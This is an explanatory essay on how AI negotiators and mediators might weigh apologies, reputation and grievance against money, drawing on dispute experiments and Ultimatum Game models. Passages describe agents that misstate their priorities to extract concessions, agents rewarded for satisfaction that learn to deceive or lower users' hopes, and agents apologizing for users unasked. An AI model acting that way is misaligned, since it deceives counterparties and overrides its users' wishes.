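# Should AI negotiators and mediators weigh grievance and honor alongside material stakes?

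## What people want from a dispute besides money

An AI negotiator bargains on behalf of its user, while an AI mediator helps two or more parties reach a settlement without representing any of them. Companies and courts now offer early versions of both. People in disputes often want more than money. They want the other side to admit what it did, publicly correct something it said in public, or leave them a way to back down without humiliation. Some refuse a settlement that offers only money. The makers of these systems therefore have to decide how much weight to give an apology or an insult relative to the sum at stake.

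Several AI experiments on disputes use the same small quarrel over a basketball jersey, which Hale, Rakshit and colleagues designed to provoke strong emotion. In their study, *KODIS* (2025), 4,061 people from over 75 countries role-played the quarrel by text chat with another person, or with OpenAI's GPT-4 if no partner was available in time.

The player cast as the buyer reads that they paid $75 for a replica of Kobe Bryant's last championship jersey, meant for a terminally ill nephew, but received the jersey of a player they had never heard of. The seller won't exchange it, replying that the listing promised a Los Angeles Lakers jersey but no particular player, and that all sales are final. The buyer notices that Bryant's name is no longer on the website and posts a review to warn other customers. The seller responds with a review calling the buyer a "SMARTASS, SLANDERER and a FRAUD."

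The participant playing the seller reads a different story. In that version, the listing never named a player, the customer has had trouble with a seller before and probably wants a lower price, and the customer's review calls an honest shopkeeper a "LIAR AND A CROOK." Nothing in the exercise settles who is right, and each participant starts out sure of being the honest one.

The buyer and seller negotiate over four things: the refund (none, partial or full), the buyer's review of the seller, the seller's review of the buyer, and whether each side apologizes. After eight messages, a player may propose a final deal or walk away, which ends the negotiation without agreement (an *impasse*).

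Only the refund is a *material stake*, meaning something that people can price and a settlement can transfer, such as money, goods, land or time. Each player's position on the refund also reflects a *grievance*, a person's belief that another party wronged them and owes them acknowledgment or redress. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong item and then doctored the listing, while the seller believes a careless or dishonest customer is smearing a good business. A grievance can be sincere and still rest on a mistake, and at least one of these accounts of the listing must be wrong.

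The reviews involve *honor*, which is standing in the eyes of others that a person must defend against insult or lose. Both role descriptions give the player a near-spotless reputation and an insulting review that threatens it. *Face* is narrower. It is the public image a person tries to keep up in a particular encounter, and it can suffer even if nobody outside the chat hears of it. A seller who has typed "all sales are final" five times loses face by paying, and might find it easier to pay if the buyer offered to send the jersey back first. The apology is a *symbolic concession*, a step with little or no material value that acknowledges the other side. Recognizing the other side's rights would be another.

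These terms classify what people want better than they classify the things people argue over. A hostile review is an insult, but it can also reduce sales, and the buyer's instructions mention the worry that other sellers will refuse to deal with the buyer. One participant, asked why keeping a bad review mattered, wrote "He's a crook and will defraud others," a reason that concerns neither the $75 nor the participant's own reputation. On average, buyers gave a little over two-fifths of their priority points to issues other than the refund, according to Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*.

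### Why a dispute is not a deal

Most research on bargaining by machine has concerned *deal-making*, in which the parties negotiate a future exchange, rather than *disputes*, in which one side alleges a wrong and the other rejects the claim. Hale and colleagues argue that calling both "negotiation" obscures many of the differences between them.

A car buyer and a dealer have no relationship yet, so each looks ahead to what it might gain, and either can look for a better deal elsewhere. The jersey buyer can't, because the transaction has already gone wrong, this seller holds the money and wrote the review, and no third party can supply the missing apology. The buyer and seller are stuck with each other, and the best either can do is limit what they lose in settling the dispute. They also disagree about the past, which makes it awkward to split the difference. A half refund is easy to define,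 but it's hard to find a midpoint when they disagree about whether someone lied.

Disputes seem to break down more often than deal-making does. About 18% of the human dialogues in KODIS ended in impasse, against 3.5% in CaSiNo, an earlier collection of chats in which pairs of people made deals over a camping trip. The two exercises differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of grievance. Still, the KODIS pairs who reached an impasse were arguing over a jersey that neither person had actually bought, and they had a financial reason to settle. Walking away earned a fixed bonus of 70 cents, while winning every point paid $3.

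AI models given the same dispute and much the same instructions differ widely in how often they reach a deal. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* and other follow-up work kept to the human dialogues, but *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) set language models against each other and compared them with people. In its human sample, 13% of disputes ended in a walk-away, compared with none for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 53% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates are a poor guide to current products, but the spread shows how much the outcome can depend on which company's model is used.

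Confusing deal-making with dispute resolution does the most damage when someone is angry. In deal-making, an angry message often signals that the sender has reached a limit, and the other party concedes because they want the deal to happen. In a dispute, the recipient thinks they did nothing wrong. Conceding would look like a confession, so they respond with an accusation of their own, appeal to their rights, or threaten to sue.

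Hale and colleagues found signs of this spiral when they had GPT-4o score every message for anger. Buyers generally started out angrier than sellers. In the dialogues that ended in impasse, sellers responded with anger and buyers got angrier still. In those that ended in agreement, sellers held back and buyers calmed down. This is a correlation, since the study didn't assign any sellers to stay calm, and a seller facing an unreasonable buyer may be more likely both to get angry and to leave. Hale and Gratch also cite an exception from work on online disputes by Friedman and colleagues, who found that a party in a vulnerable position may not return anger. Even so, a negotiating agent trained mostly on deals could learn that anger works, then use it on people it makes less willing to settle.

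### Whose side the system is on

A negotiator owes loyalty to one user. An agent acting for the jersey buyer should press for what the buyer wants, and needs to care about the seller's feelings only as far as the buyer does or the bargaining requires, though it still owes the seller some honesty. This is harder than it sounds because the agent first has to find out what the buyer wants. If the buyer mainly wants the word "fraud" off the internet, an agent that gets $75 but leaves the review up has misjudged the buyer's goal.

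Consumer products have moved quickly in this direction. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dated December 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had opened its personal agents, called dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI says a dot can catch an increase in an internet bill and look for a better offer, or notice that the price of a television the user bought has dropped by $300, check the store's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. Prayoga's *OpenAI Perluas Akses Agen AI Dots ke Pengguna ChatGPT Plus* (2026) reports that the agents also shop and manage email. In November, OpenAI had added a payment feature that lets them complete purchases, at first for a limited number of American subscribers, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026).

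Other agents already do something closer to arguing. Grok Bot phones businesses for paying subscribers, works through the phone menus, waits on hold and negotiates bills. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that Grok Bot's terms leave the user legally responsible for the calls. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, an executive coach in San Francisco says she handed her Poshmark and Etsy returns to an agent called Fo and got $250 back. She used to let such returns go because they were too annoying to pursue.

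Sellers are automating as well. Amazon's cloud division has released agents for customer service departments that predict returns and process refunds (PYMNTS, *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds*, 2026). A real version of the jersey dispute could therefore soon have software on both sides. The software would probably settle the $75 well, but it is much less clear who would be apologizing to whom.

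All these tasks have a monetary value, which makes it easy to check whether the agent did its job. Its loyalty is harder to check. Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents collect more data and receive more trust than earlier software but have less responsibility, and that this suits surveillance pricing, in which a company sets each customer's price from what it knows about them. An agent that learns how badly its user wants an apology has information the other side would pay for.

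A mediator has different duties. It must stay neutral and leave the decision to the parties. Hale and Gratch describe a common view that a mediator should help people settle voluntarily and never impose a solution, a principle mediators call self-determination. They gave human and AI mediators identical instructions to let the two sides work things out if they could. The mediators were to step in when the talk turned to personal attacks, when the parties deadlocked or misunderstood each other, when someone asked for help, or when one side made unreasonable demands.

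That last item takes more judgment to handle than it seems. Suppose the buyer will not settle until the seller apologizes for lying, and the seller sincerely believes there was no lie. A mediator that considers only money will find the demand unreasonable, because it blocks a deal and gets the buyer no extra money. No mediator may tell the buyer to be content with the cash, but one that takes grievances seriously might ask what the apology would have to contain, and whether regret about the nephew's present would be enough.

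Most mediation tools in use do not attempt that conversation. AI mediation is not yet the norm, and most of the software assists trained human mediators, according to the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School's *AI Mediation*. Two court tools do clerical work that comes before a settlement. Since December 2, 2025, people with small claims in Singapore have been able to use a generative AI tool that summarizes the issues, arguments and evidence in their case, Mothership's *Making small claims at S'pore State Courts* (2025) reports. The Singapore Courts expect that parties who understand each other's situation better may then negotiate a settlement themselves. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, a system described in the American Arbitration Association's *Scaling Court Diversion* reads filings to help court staff decide which credit card debt cases qualify for a conciliation program.

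Amica, an AI-assisted service from Australia's legal aid bodies, has helped more than 17,000 separating couples agree on property and some parenting questions since 2020. The figure comes from CBA National's *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (2026), an opinion piece in which Jason Ward urges Canadian courts to host a similar service. No Canadian court does so yet, but a private firm, ODR.com, markets a family platform to courts in Canada and the United States.

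Choudhury reports in *AI can assist mediation but can never replace a human mediator* that India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, accepts that AI can make mediation cheaper and more efficient but warns against letting it replace human judgment. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain that clients who consult AI arrive with unrealistic expectations and that their cases are harder to settle. Diplomats have also begun to use AI in their preparations.

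### Three policies

The maker of an AI negotiator or mediator can choose among three policies toward grievance and honor. The simplest is to ignore them. The negotiator goes after the refund, and the mediator looks for a figure that both sides can accept. A figure is easy to verify, and nobody has to guess at anyone's feelings. Sometimes a figure is enough. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School describes a stalled case handled by the mediator Myer Sankary, in which a landlord demanded $550,000 over a lease and a guarantor refused to pay more than $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT for a number, kept the answer of $275,000 to himself, and got both sides to agree to accept it, unseen, if their talks failed. They resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000. This single anecdote is ambiguous, because the parties apparently returned to the table out of reluctance to let a chatbot decide,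 which is a feeling about how the decision gets made.

The second policy treats grievance and honor as obstacles to a material settlement or as means of reaching one. A system following this policy would try to calm anger because anger blocks agreement, and it would offer an apology because an apology costs little and may bring the price down. It could be very attentive to feelings and still measure its success by the refund.

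The third policy counts grievance and honor as stakes in their own right, so an acknowledgment can make a settlement better for a person even if the money stays the same.

In an ordinary chat the second and third policies may produce identical messages, but they lead to different actions when the money no longer depends on the feelings. If the seller agrees at once to a full refund, an agent following the second policy has no further use for an apology and closes the case, while an agent following the third still has to ask whether the buyer wants one. The opposite case, an apology without a refund, occurs in a dialogue that *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) prints as an example, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing both sides of the jersey dispute. The AI buyer writes that an apology matters most and offers to drop the refund for it. In the final deal, the seller apologizes, both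 reviews come down and no money changes hands. Since a model was only playing a role, the exchange is no evidence of what a real customer would trade. But if the agent had been acting for a real customer, the result would count as a total loss of $75 under the first two policies and could count as a win under the third, provided that the apology was what the customer had wanted all along.

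## Giving an apology or an insult a weight in the agent's goal

The simplest way for an agent to learn how much an apology matters to its user is to ask the user to divide 100 points among everything they want from the dispute. The agent then tries to win as many of those points as it can.

Hale and colleagues built KODIS (short for "Kobe dispute corpus") around numbers of this kind. In bargaining games, researchers often give each player a payoff table that fixes what the player wants. The KODIS players instead read their side of the story, divided the 100 points themselves among the refund, the two reviews and an apology from the other side, and justified each figure in a sentence. After the chat they ranked the issues again, guessed how the other person would rank them, and answered questions about each side's tactics and how they felt about the outcome. The corpus therefore links players'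 stated priorities to their messages, the outcomes they got and their feelings about those outcomes.

The team recruited the players between November 2023 and June 2024 on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. The players came from many countries, but Americans dominate the sample, making up 826 of the roughly 1,300 pairs in which both players came from the same country. Since no player had actually lost $75, the points show what people think they would want in such a dispute, which may differ from what a cheated customer wants.

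Scoring a settlement takes one line of arithmetic. Each issue has a weight *w*, the points the person gave it, and a level *ℓ*, which runs from 0 for that person's worst result to 1 for the best. A half refund counts as 0.5. The person's score *U* is the sum over the four issues:

U = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃ + w₄ℓ₄

A KODIS player who reached a deal worth 60 points earned 60% of the $3 bonus.

### The jersey dispute in points

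Hale and Gratch give average weights for both roles. They took the buyer's weights from the KODIS averages and assigned them to an AI model playing the buyer in their own experiment. The seller's weights are averages for people playing the seller.

| What the party wants | Buyer | Average seller |
|---|---|---|
| To get the refund / to avoid paying it | 57 | 38.9 |
| The other side's review removed | 16 | 30.3 |
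| Own review kept up | 14 | 15.7 |
| An apology from the other side | 13 | 15.1 |

Suppose the two sides only split the money evenly. The buyer gets half of 57, or 28.5 points, plus 14 for keeping their review up, which makes 42.5 in all. The seller gets half of 38.9 plus 15.7, or 35.15. If they split the money the same way but also take down both reviews and apologize to each other, both do far better. The buyer loses the 14 points but gains 16 for the removal of the seller's review and 13 for the apology, and ends with 57.5. The seller ends with 64.85.

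| Settlement | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half refund, nothing else | 42.5 | 35.15 | 77.65 |
| Half refund, both reviews removed, both apologize | 57.5 | 64.85 | 122.35 |
| Full refund, nothing else | 71 | 15.7 | 86.7 |
| Full refund, both reviews removed, both apologize | 86 | 45.4 | 131.4 |
| No refund, both reviews removed, only the seller apologizes | 29 | 69.2 | 98.2 |

An average seller who refunds all $75 and gets an apology and a clean reputation scores 45.4, which is higher than the score for a half refund with nothing else. An agent that bargains only over money would never find that trade. It would push to keep $37.50 for the seller and leave the seller worse off by the seller's own account.

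The bottom row is the apology-for-no-refund deal, which is poor for a buyer with average weights but still better than walking away. KODIS paid 70 cents for an impasse, equal to about 23 points, so any deal worth less than that was worse than none. In one of the angrier transcripts, the seller's last offer is no refund, no apologies and both reviews down. The buyer has already told the seller to "go screw yourself," and the chat ends in a walkout. The offer was worth only 16 points to an average buyer, so although leaving looks like pure temper, it may also have paid better than accepting.

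No actual seller need resemble the average. The standard deviation of the sellers' apology weight was 12.8 points around a mean of 15.1, so some sellers barely cared and others cared a great deal. Such differences create room for trades, and Hale and colleagues measure the room with a quantity called *integrative potential*. Write the buyer's four weights as a list B and the seller's as a list S, in the same order of issues. Then

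IP = 1 − (B · S) / (‖B‖ × ‖S‖)

where B · S means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, and ‖B‖ is the square root of the sum of B's squared entries. The result is 0 when the two sides have identical priorities and 1 when their priorities don't overlap at all. A buyer who cares only about the refund and a seller who cares only about the buyer's review have an integrative potential of 1, and each can get everything they want.

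For the average weights above, the formula gives about 0.08, which suggests that the parties have almost nothing to trade. Yet their combined score in the table rises from 77.65 to 131.4. Much of the discrepancy comes from the apologies. Both sides can receive an apology, whereas only one can win the argument over the refund or over whether a particular review stays up. The formula treats a shared wish for an apology like a shared wish for the same $75. If the buyer and the seller each put all 100 points on receiving an apology, their integrative potential would be zero, even though two apologies would give each of them a perfect score. A mediator that used this measure to decide which disputes were worth its effort would pass over some of those that are easiest to settle.

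Adding the two scores together raises a separate problem for a mediator. The total is highest with a full refund, because the buyer gains 28.5 points from the second half of the money and the seller loses only 19.45. A mediator that maximized the total would therefore side with the buyer on the $75 only because the buyer assigned more points to it. Everyone gets 100 points however much the whole dispute matters to them, so one person's point is not obviously worth the same as another's.

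### What an apology costs the person who gives it

The players could assign points to receiving an apology but not to withholding one. In the arithmetic above, a side loses no points by apologizing, so each side should apologize as soon as it gets anything in return.

People don't behave that way. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) includes a KODIS chat in which the seller offers $50 for the returned jersey, suggests that both drop their reviews, and asks for an apology. The buyer agrees to drop the reviews and will return the jersey for a full refund, but refuses to apologize "because I did nothing wrong." The chat moves on to accusations of lying and threats to call the authorities, and the seller walks out.

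A dialogue from Hale and Gratch's experiment comes even closer to a deal. After a nudge from a human mediator, the seller agrees to a full refund if the buyer returns the jersey, but also wants the buyer to remove the review and apologize. The buyer will return the jersey but won't apologize unless the seller admits the mistake, and the seller gives up on the negotiation. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer using the weights in the table, which didn't reward it for refusing. It ended with zero points when the 57-point refund was within reach.

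The fix is to subtract *c* points from the score of anyone who apologizes. This penalty might represent humiliation, fear that other customers will read the apology as a confession, or an objection to saying something false. Exchanging apologies then changes the buyer's score by 13 − *c* and the seller's by 15.1 − *c*. The buyer gains only if *c* is below 13. If *c* is 14, the seller still wants the exchange but the buyer doesn't.

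Bundling can hide this. A half refund with apologies and both reviews removed is better for the buyer than a half refund alone as long as c is below 15, because removing the reviews gives the buyer a net 2 points. But if c is 14, the buyer would do better still with the half refund and the reviews removed but no apologies, and an agent that compared only the first two packages would miss that option.

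Leaving out c is especially harmful when software writes the apology. A language model can produce a gracious one in a second, but the user has to live with it. An agent that scored deals by the original formula would apologize on its user's behalf whenever doing so gained anything at all, even for things the user never did. The agent's maker should get the user's consent first, or at least ask how much the user would mind.

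The formula also lets every wish be exchanged for money. If $75 is worth 57 points to the buyer, a point is worth about $1.32, and the seller's apology is worth about $17. By the same calculation, an apology from the buyer is worth about $29 to the average seller. Some users will find such a price sensible, but others will not accept any amount of money in place of an apology, and a points scale cannot represent what they want.

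Another weakness of simple addition is that the value of one concession often depends on another. A private "sorry" from a seller whose public review still calls the buyer a fraud is probably worth very little, but the formula gives it the full 13 points. An agent could handle this by counting the apology only if the review also comes down. That rule is easy to program, but it is hard to learn which conditions a given user has in mind, since people rarely list them.

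### When the points are wrong

An agent that collects the points only at the start may later pursue something its user no longer wants. Hale and Gratch asked for preferences again after the dispute and found an average rank correlation of .58 with the earlier answers, where 1 means that the order stayed the same. This is a big change, since someone ranking four issues who swapped their top two and also their bottom two would score .6.

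It isn't clear why the answers changed. Some players may have discovered during the quarrel what bothered them. Others may have failed to get the refund and decided that they had never much wanted it, and some probably filled in the first form carelessly. An agent should change its goal when a user discovers what matters to them, but a user who is only making peace with a bad result might have been better served by an agent that kept pushing for the refund. In either case, it seems sensible for the agent to ask the user again what they want before accepting a deal, though perhaps not right after an insult from the other side.

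Even a careful user may give bad numbers. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson note in *The Misrepresentation Game* that people have trouble putting figures on their preferences and find it much easier to say which of two things they prefer. So an agent might do better to offer the buyer choices, such as half the refund with an apology or the full refund without one. A buyer who picks the apology values it at more than half the refund, and a few more questions of this kind would narrow the weight further.

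Paying people by their points, as KODIS did, gives them a reason to pursue their stated priorities, but it doesn't ensure that they state those priorities honestly. A player who cared only about the bonus, and who understood the rule before assigning points, would put all 100 on whatever the other side was most likely to concede.

Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators to recall two recent negotiations, list everything that had mattered to them, and rate each item from 1 to 7. People mentioned the terms of the deal most often, but rated them no higher than the rest. Almost nobody mentioned an acknowledgment of wrongdoing, presumably because most of the negotiations involved no wrong to acknowledge. The few who did rated it 6.6 on average in business negotiations and 7 in personal ones.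 So few ratings are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a want that is absent from most negotiations and very strong when it appears. An agent that works from a fixed list of typical goals could easily leave it out.

Saving face got some of the lowest ratings in the same survey, averaging about 3.3 in business negotiations and 3.5 in personal ones. It may matter less than theorists suppose, or people may dislike admitting that they care about looking foolish. Curhan and his coauthors acknowledge that participants may hold values they are unwilling to report. An agent that asks its users directly will run into the same reluctance.

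### Demands made in order to drop them

The other side has its own reasons to distort the points. Suppose the buyer doesn't care about an apology and the seller would hate to give one. The buyer can still demand one, then present dropping the demand as a concession and ask for a bigger refund in return.

O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied this tactic in a laboratory simulation. It relies on a common-value issue, meaning one on which both parties want the same outcome, often without realizing it. Participants misrepresented their wishes on such an issue in 28% of negotiations, and doing so led to favorable outcomes for them. Some lied about what they wanted, while others kept quiet when the other person offered what they wanted. The tactic was more common among negotiators focused on their own gain and less common when both parties had noticed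 their shared interest. The 28% figure comes from one laboratory task, so it can't be used to estimate how many demands for an apology are fake.

The jersey figures show why an apology suits the purpose. Raising a half refund to a full one lowers the seller's score by 19.45 points. If apologizing would lower it by 20, a seller who believes that the dispute can end only with an apology or more money will pay the extra $37.50. The buyer gets that money even if they never wanted an apology.

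Software could do this systematically. Gratch and his coauthors worked out what a selfish agent should pretend to want when it faces an honest person who accepts any deal that looks fair and efficient. Under the paper's assumptions, if the agent knows the person's priorities, its best lie is to claim the same ones. In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at $5, while she values apples at $10 each and oranges at nothing. If both are honest, he takes the oranges and one apple, she takes two apples, and each gets $20 worth of fruit. If she claims to like all fruit equally, an even split looks fair. He takes the oranges, worth $15 to him, and she takes the apples, worth $30 to her.

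The lie works because people already tend to assume that the other side wants what they want. In an online experiment, Gratch and colleagues had 75 people read a scripted negotiation over fruit and decide whether to accept the final offer, which was the same in every version. When the partner had lied, 88% accepted, compared with 58% when the partner had been honest. People also rated the liar's offer as fairer, at 3.7 against 2.8 on a five-point scale, and trusted the liar no less. Honesty hurt the partner because it let people see how much the partner was keeping. These deals were imaginary and involved no grievance, and an angry customer might be more suspicious.

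A seller who mostly wanted the buyer to delete a review could use the same lie. The seller's agent would learn that the buyer wants the refund above all, claim that the money matters just as much to the seller, and present a half refund as a painful sacrifice. The buyer would then feel obliged to delete the review.

It is hard to tell when a buyer is bluffing about wanting an apology. Even a sincere buyer with average weights should drop the demand in return for anything over about $17. Granting the apology is a better test. If the seller doesn't much mind apologizing, the seller's agent can offer an apology immediately, with the seller's agreement, and a bluffing buyer can no longer trade the demand for money. The test isn't worth using when the seller would find apologizing painful, which is also when a buyer can gain by bluffing.

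Mediators face a similar problem. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, both the human and the AI mediators could see each party's stated points, which helps mediators find trades. Real parties who knew that a mediator was adding up points would have good reason to shift theirs to whatever they most wanted the mediator to deliver.

### Measuring how people feel afterwards

The points also leave out how people treat each other during the talks. Late in the transcript that ended in a walkout, the seller calls the buyer "a liar and a thief," and neither side's score changes. To measure that kind of damage, players in KODIS were asked how they felt at the end, using a short version of the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire that Curhan and his coauthors developed. They define subjective value as the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation.

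The wants that the 103 people had listed fell into 20 categories. Fifteen negotiation specialists then sorted 40 example cards into piles, and four groups emerged: feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process, and the relationship with the other party. The finished questionnaire has four questions for each group, all on a seven-point scale. The questions cover, for example, whether people felt they had lost in the negotiation, whether they lost face, whether the other side listened to their concerns, and whether they came away trusting the other side.

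Curhan and colleagues tested whether the answers predicted anything by having 104 business students negotiate a sale of recycling equipment in randomly assigned pairs. The students' points were only weakly related to their satisfaction with the outcome (a correlation of .25) and not significantly related to their feelings about self, process or relationship. Near the end of the course, the students rated three former opponents as possible teammates for an exercise that counted toward their grades. Students who had come away with better feelings were more eager to team up with that opponent, while the number of points they had won against the person made no difference.

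Similar results hold over longer periods. Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, surveyed people who had negotiated job offers. Those who felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and jobs a year later and less inclined to leave, while the economic terms had no apparent effect on these outcomes. A considerate employer could explain both the pleasant negotiation and the later satisfaction, so the survey can't establish that one caused the other. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, had people negotiate twice. Better feelings after the first round were associated with better individual and joint results in the second, even after the researchers controlled for each person's economic results in the first.

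MIT News reports that Curhan occasionally found exceptions, in which the good feeling from one success damaged later negotiations. Most of this evidence also comes from deal-making, where people often meet again, whereas the jersey buyer may never deal with this seller again. In that case, a prediction about the next negotiation is of little use, and the feelings matter only if they have value in themselves.

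The questionnaire also fits disputes imperfectly. None of its 16 questions is about whether the other side admitted doing wrong. Of its four groups of questions, the one that includes losing face is the least reliable, since the answers in it are the least consistent with one another.

An agent may be able to estimate some of an opponent's questionnaire answers during a dispute, when it can't give them the questionnaire. Rakshit and his coauthors had GPT-4o rate the emotions in each message of about 400 KODIS disputes and used only those ratings to predict the questionnaire scores. The ratings accounted for almost half the variation in buyers' feelings about the process and the relationship. A model that can infer this much from a chat could warn its user that a deal is about to go wrong even though its material terms look fine.

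It would be a mistake to go further and make good feelings the agent's goal. The people whom the liar fooled over the fruit rated the offer as fairer, so an agent rewarded for the other side's satisfaction could learn to deceive them. An agent rewarded for its own user's satisfaction could raise its ratings more easily, by persuading users to hope for less. Curhan and his coauthors cite experiments in which people who focused on ambitious targets won better terms and felt worse about them. The questionnaire is safer as a check on the points. If users whose agents score well keep reporting that they lost face, the agents are missing a weight or a penalty.

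## Refusing an unfair offer on the user's behalf

An agent that only adds up points will accept any deal worth more than an impasse, however insulting it is. If the jersey seller offered $5 to make the buyer go away, such an agent would take it, but many buyers would refuse. An AI negotiator acting for the buyer has to decide whether to turn down money that would go to its user.

### The Ultimatum Game

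Economists study this choice with the Ultimatum Game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. A proposer receives a sum of money and offers a share of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, and there are no counteroffers. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single cent, and a proposer who knew that would offer one.

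Real players behave very differently, and researchers have replicated the game several thousand times, according to *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*. In the experiment in *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, people accepted only 25% of offers of a tenth of the money, but 99% of equal splits. Proposers seem to anticipate this. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) cites an analysis of 96 studies in which the average offer was 41.5% of the money.

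People also cared where the money came from. In *Cooperative Behavior*, they accepted more offers when the other player had contributed more to the pot, and fewest when they had contributed more themselves. The jersey buyer, who contributed the whole $75, resembles the players who accepted the fewest offers.

### The lowest offer worth taking

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 that accounts for such refusals. Let *x* be the responder's money and *y* the proposer's. The responder's satisfaction *U* is

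U = x − α(y − x) if x is less than y

U = x − β(x − y) otherwise

The number α measures how much the person dislikes having less than the other player, and β how much they dislike having more. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives typical human estimates of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β.

Suppose the players are dividing 10 units and the proposer offers *s*, which is less than 5. The proposer would keep 10 − s, so the gap between them is 10 − 2s. Refusing gives both players zero, which makes U zero as well. The responder should therefore accept only if

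s − α(10 − 2s) ≥ 0

Collecting the terms in s gives s(1 + 2α) ≥ 10α, so the lowest acceptable offer is

s = 10α / (1 + 2α)

The lowest acceptable offer out of 10 is about 2.7 for α = 0.6 and 3.3 for α = 1. With α = 0.6, an offer of 2 has a value of 2 − 0.6 × 6 = −1.6, which is worse than nothing, while an offer of 3 has a value of 0.6. The lowest acceptable offer never exceeds 5, however large α gets, so nobody in this model refuses an equal split.

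That last feature is a problem in a dispute. A buyer who applied the formula to the $75 would refuse anything under about $20 or $25 and always accept half. But a buyer who thinks the seller cheated them doesn't regard $37.50 each as fair. An agent that borrowed the formula would have to replace the equal split with whatever its user believes they are owed.

### Why people refuse

Two users with the same threshold can have different reasons for it. One may dislike inequality, as the formula assumes, and prefer that both sides get nothing rather than 2 for themselves and 8 for the other side. Another may be enforcing a norm, giving up money now so that the proposer learns to make better offers. A spiteful user wants the other side to lose money and will give up their own to make that happen. And some people refuse out of self-respect, which, unlike honor or face, doesn't require an audience.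 They don't want to be someone who puts up with such treatment.

An agent could separate some of these motives by asking whether the user would still refuse if they were never going to deal with this person again and nobody would hear of it. It could also ask whether they would refuse if the other side kept its share even after a refusal, as in the impunity game devised by Bolton and Zwick.

| Main reason for refusing | One-off deal that nobody hears of | Other side keeps its share regardless |
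|---|---|---|
| Dislike of inequality | Refuse | Accept |
| Teaching the other side a norm | Accept | Accept |
| Spite | Refuse | Accept |
| Self-respect | Refuse | Refuse |

Real people don't fit neatly into the table, and the experiments suggest that no single reason explains every refusal. Civai, Corradi-Dell'Acqua and their colleagues asked people to respond to offers both for themselves and on behalf of a third party. *Rejecting unfairness* reports that participants rejected unfair offers equally often in both roles. Wounded self-respect can't explain that, since the third-party offers weren't made to the people deciding on them.

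In a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, people rejected fewer low offers from a computer than from a human, but they still rejected many of the computer's offers, even though no human would have got the larger share, as *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* points out. The other explanations, spite toward a person and a wish to teach one a lesson, make little sense there.

The reason matters to an agent because it determines what a refusal can achieve. Suppose a supplier offers the user 2 out of 10 when it could offer 5. Refusing costs the user 2 now and gains 3 in every later deal if the supplier raises its offer to 5. With one more deal to come, refusing pays only if the supplier is more than two-thirds likely to do so. With five more, a chance of about 13% is enough. If there are no later deals, refusing can't earn the money back. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated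 interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) models repeated deals like these. Its players choose between a high and a low offer or demand, and respond to each other's last move.

Refusing unfair offers doesn't always lead to better ones. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), 300 pairs of simulated people, run by language models, bargained for ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40 out of 100 to 26.9. Rejections rose to 19% in the seventh round and then dropped to about 2%, so responders were accepting lower offers at the end than at the start.

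A spiteful refusal brings no such later gain. Turning down 2 out of 10 leaves both sides with nothing, and the user gets only the other side's loss. Whether an agent should count that loss as a benefit to the user is a moral question.

Norm enforcement also creates a conflict of interest for the agent's maker. The jersey buyer may never deal with this seller again, but a company whose agents represent a million buyers will. If its agents refuse low offers, sellers may learn to treat all its customers better, at the expense of the customers whose offers were refused. An agent that owes loyalty to one user should ask before giving up that user's refund to benefit the others.

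### Spite combined with moral reasoning

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe model people as having two motives. One is α, which they describe as spite. The other is κ, the weight a person puts on a moral test of their strategy, which is to consider what they would get if the other player used it too. Someone who demands 4 but would offer only 2 fails this test, because two such people would never reach a deal.

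For someone whose own offers are at least as high as their demands, and who values each extra unit of money equally, the lowest acceptable offer out of 10 in this model works out as

s = 10α / (1 − κ + 2α)

With κ = 0, this is the Fehr-Schmidt threshold. If α is 0.6, raising κ from 0 to 0.25 lifts the threshold from 2.7 to about 3.1. If α is zero, the threshold is zero for any κ below 1. So spite (α) is necessary and sufficient for refusing a positive offer, and morality (κ) only amplifies its effect. This happens because raising κ in the model reduces the weight on a person's own money but leaves the dislike of being behind at full strength.

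Despite the word "spite," the result can't show that a user who refuses $5 is being malicious. The model's α is the same quantity that Fehr and Schmidt interpret as dislike of inequality, and the paper acknowledges that the two interpretations are equivalent in its setting. The model also leaves out reciprocity, the wish to answer bad treatment with bad treatment.

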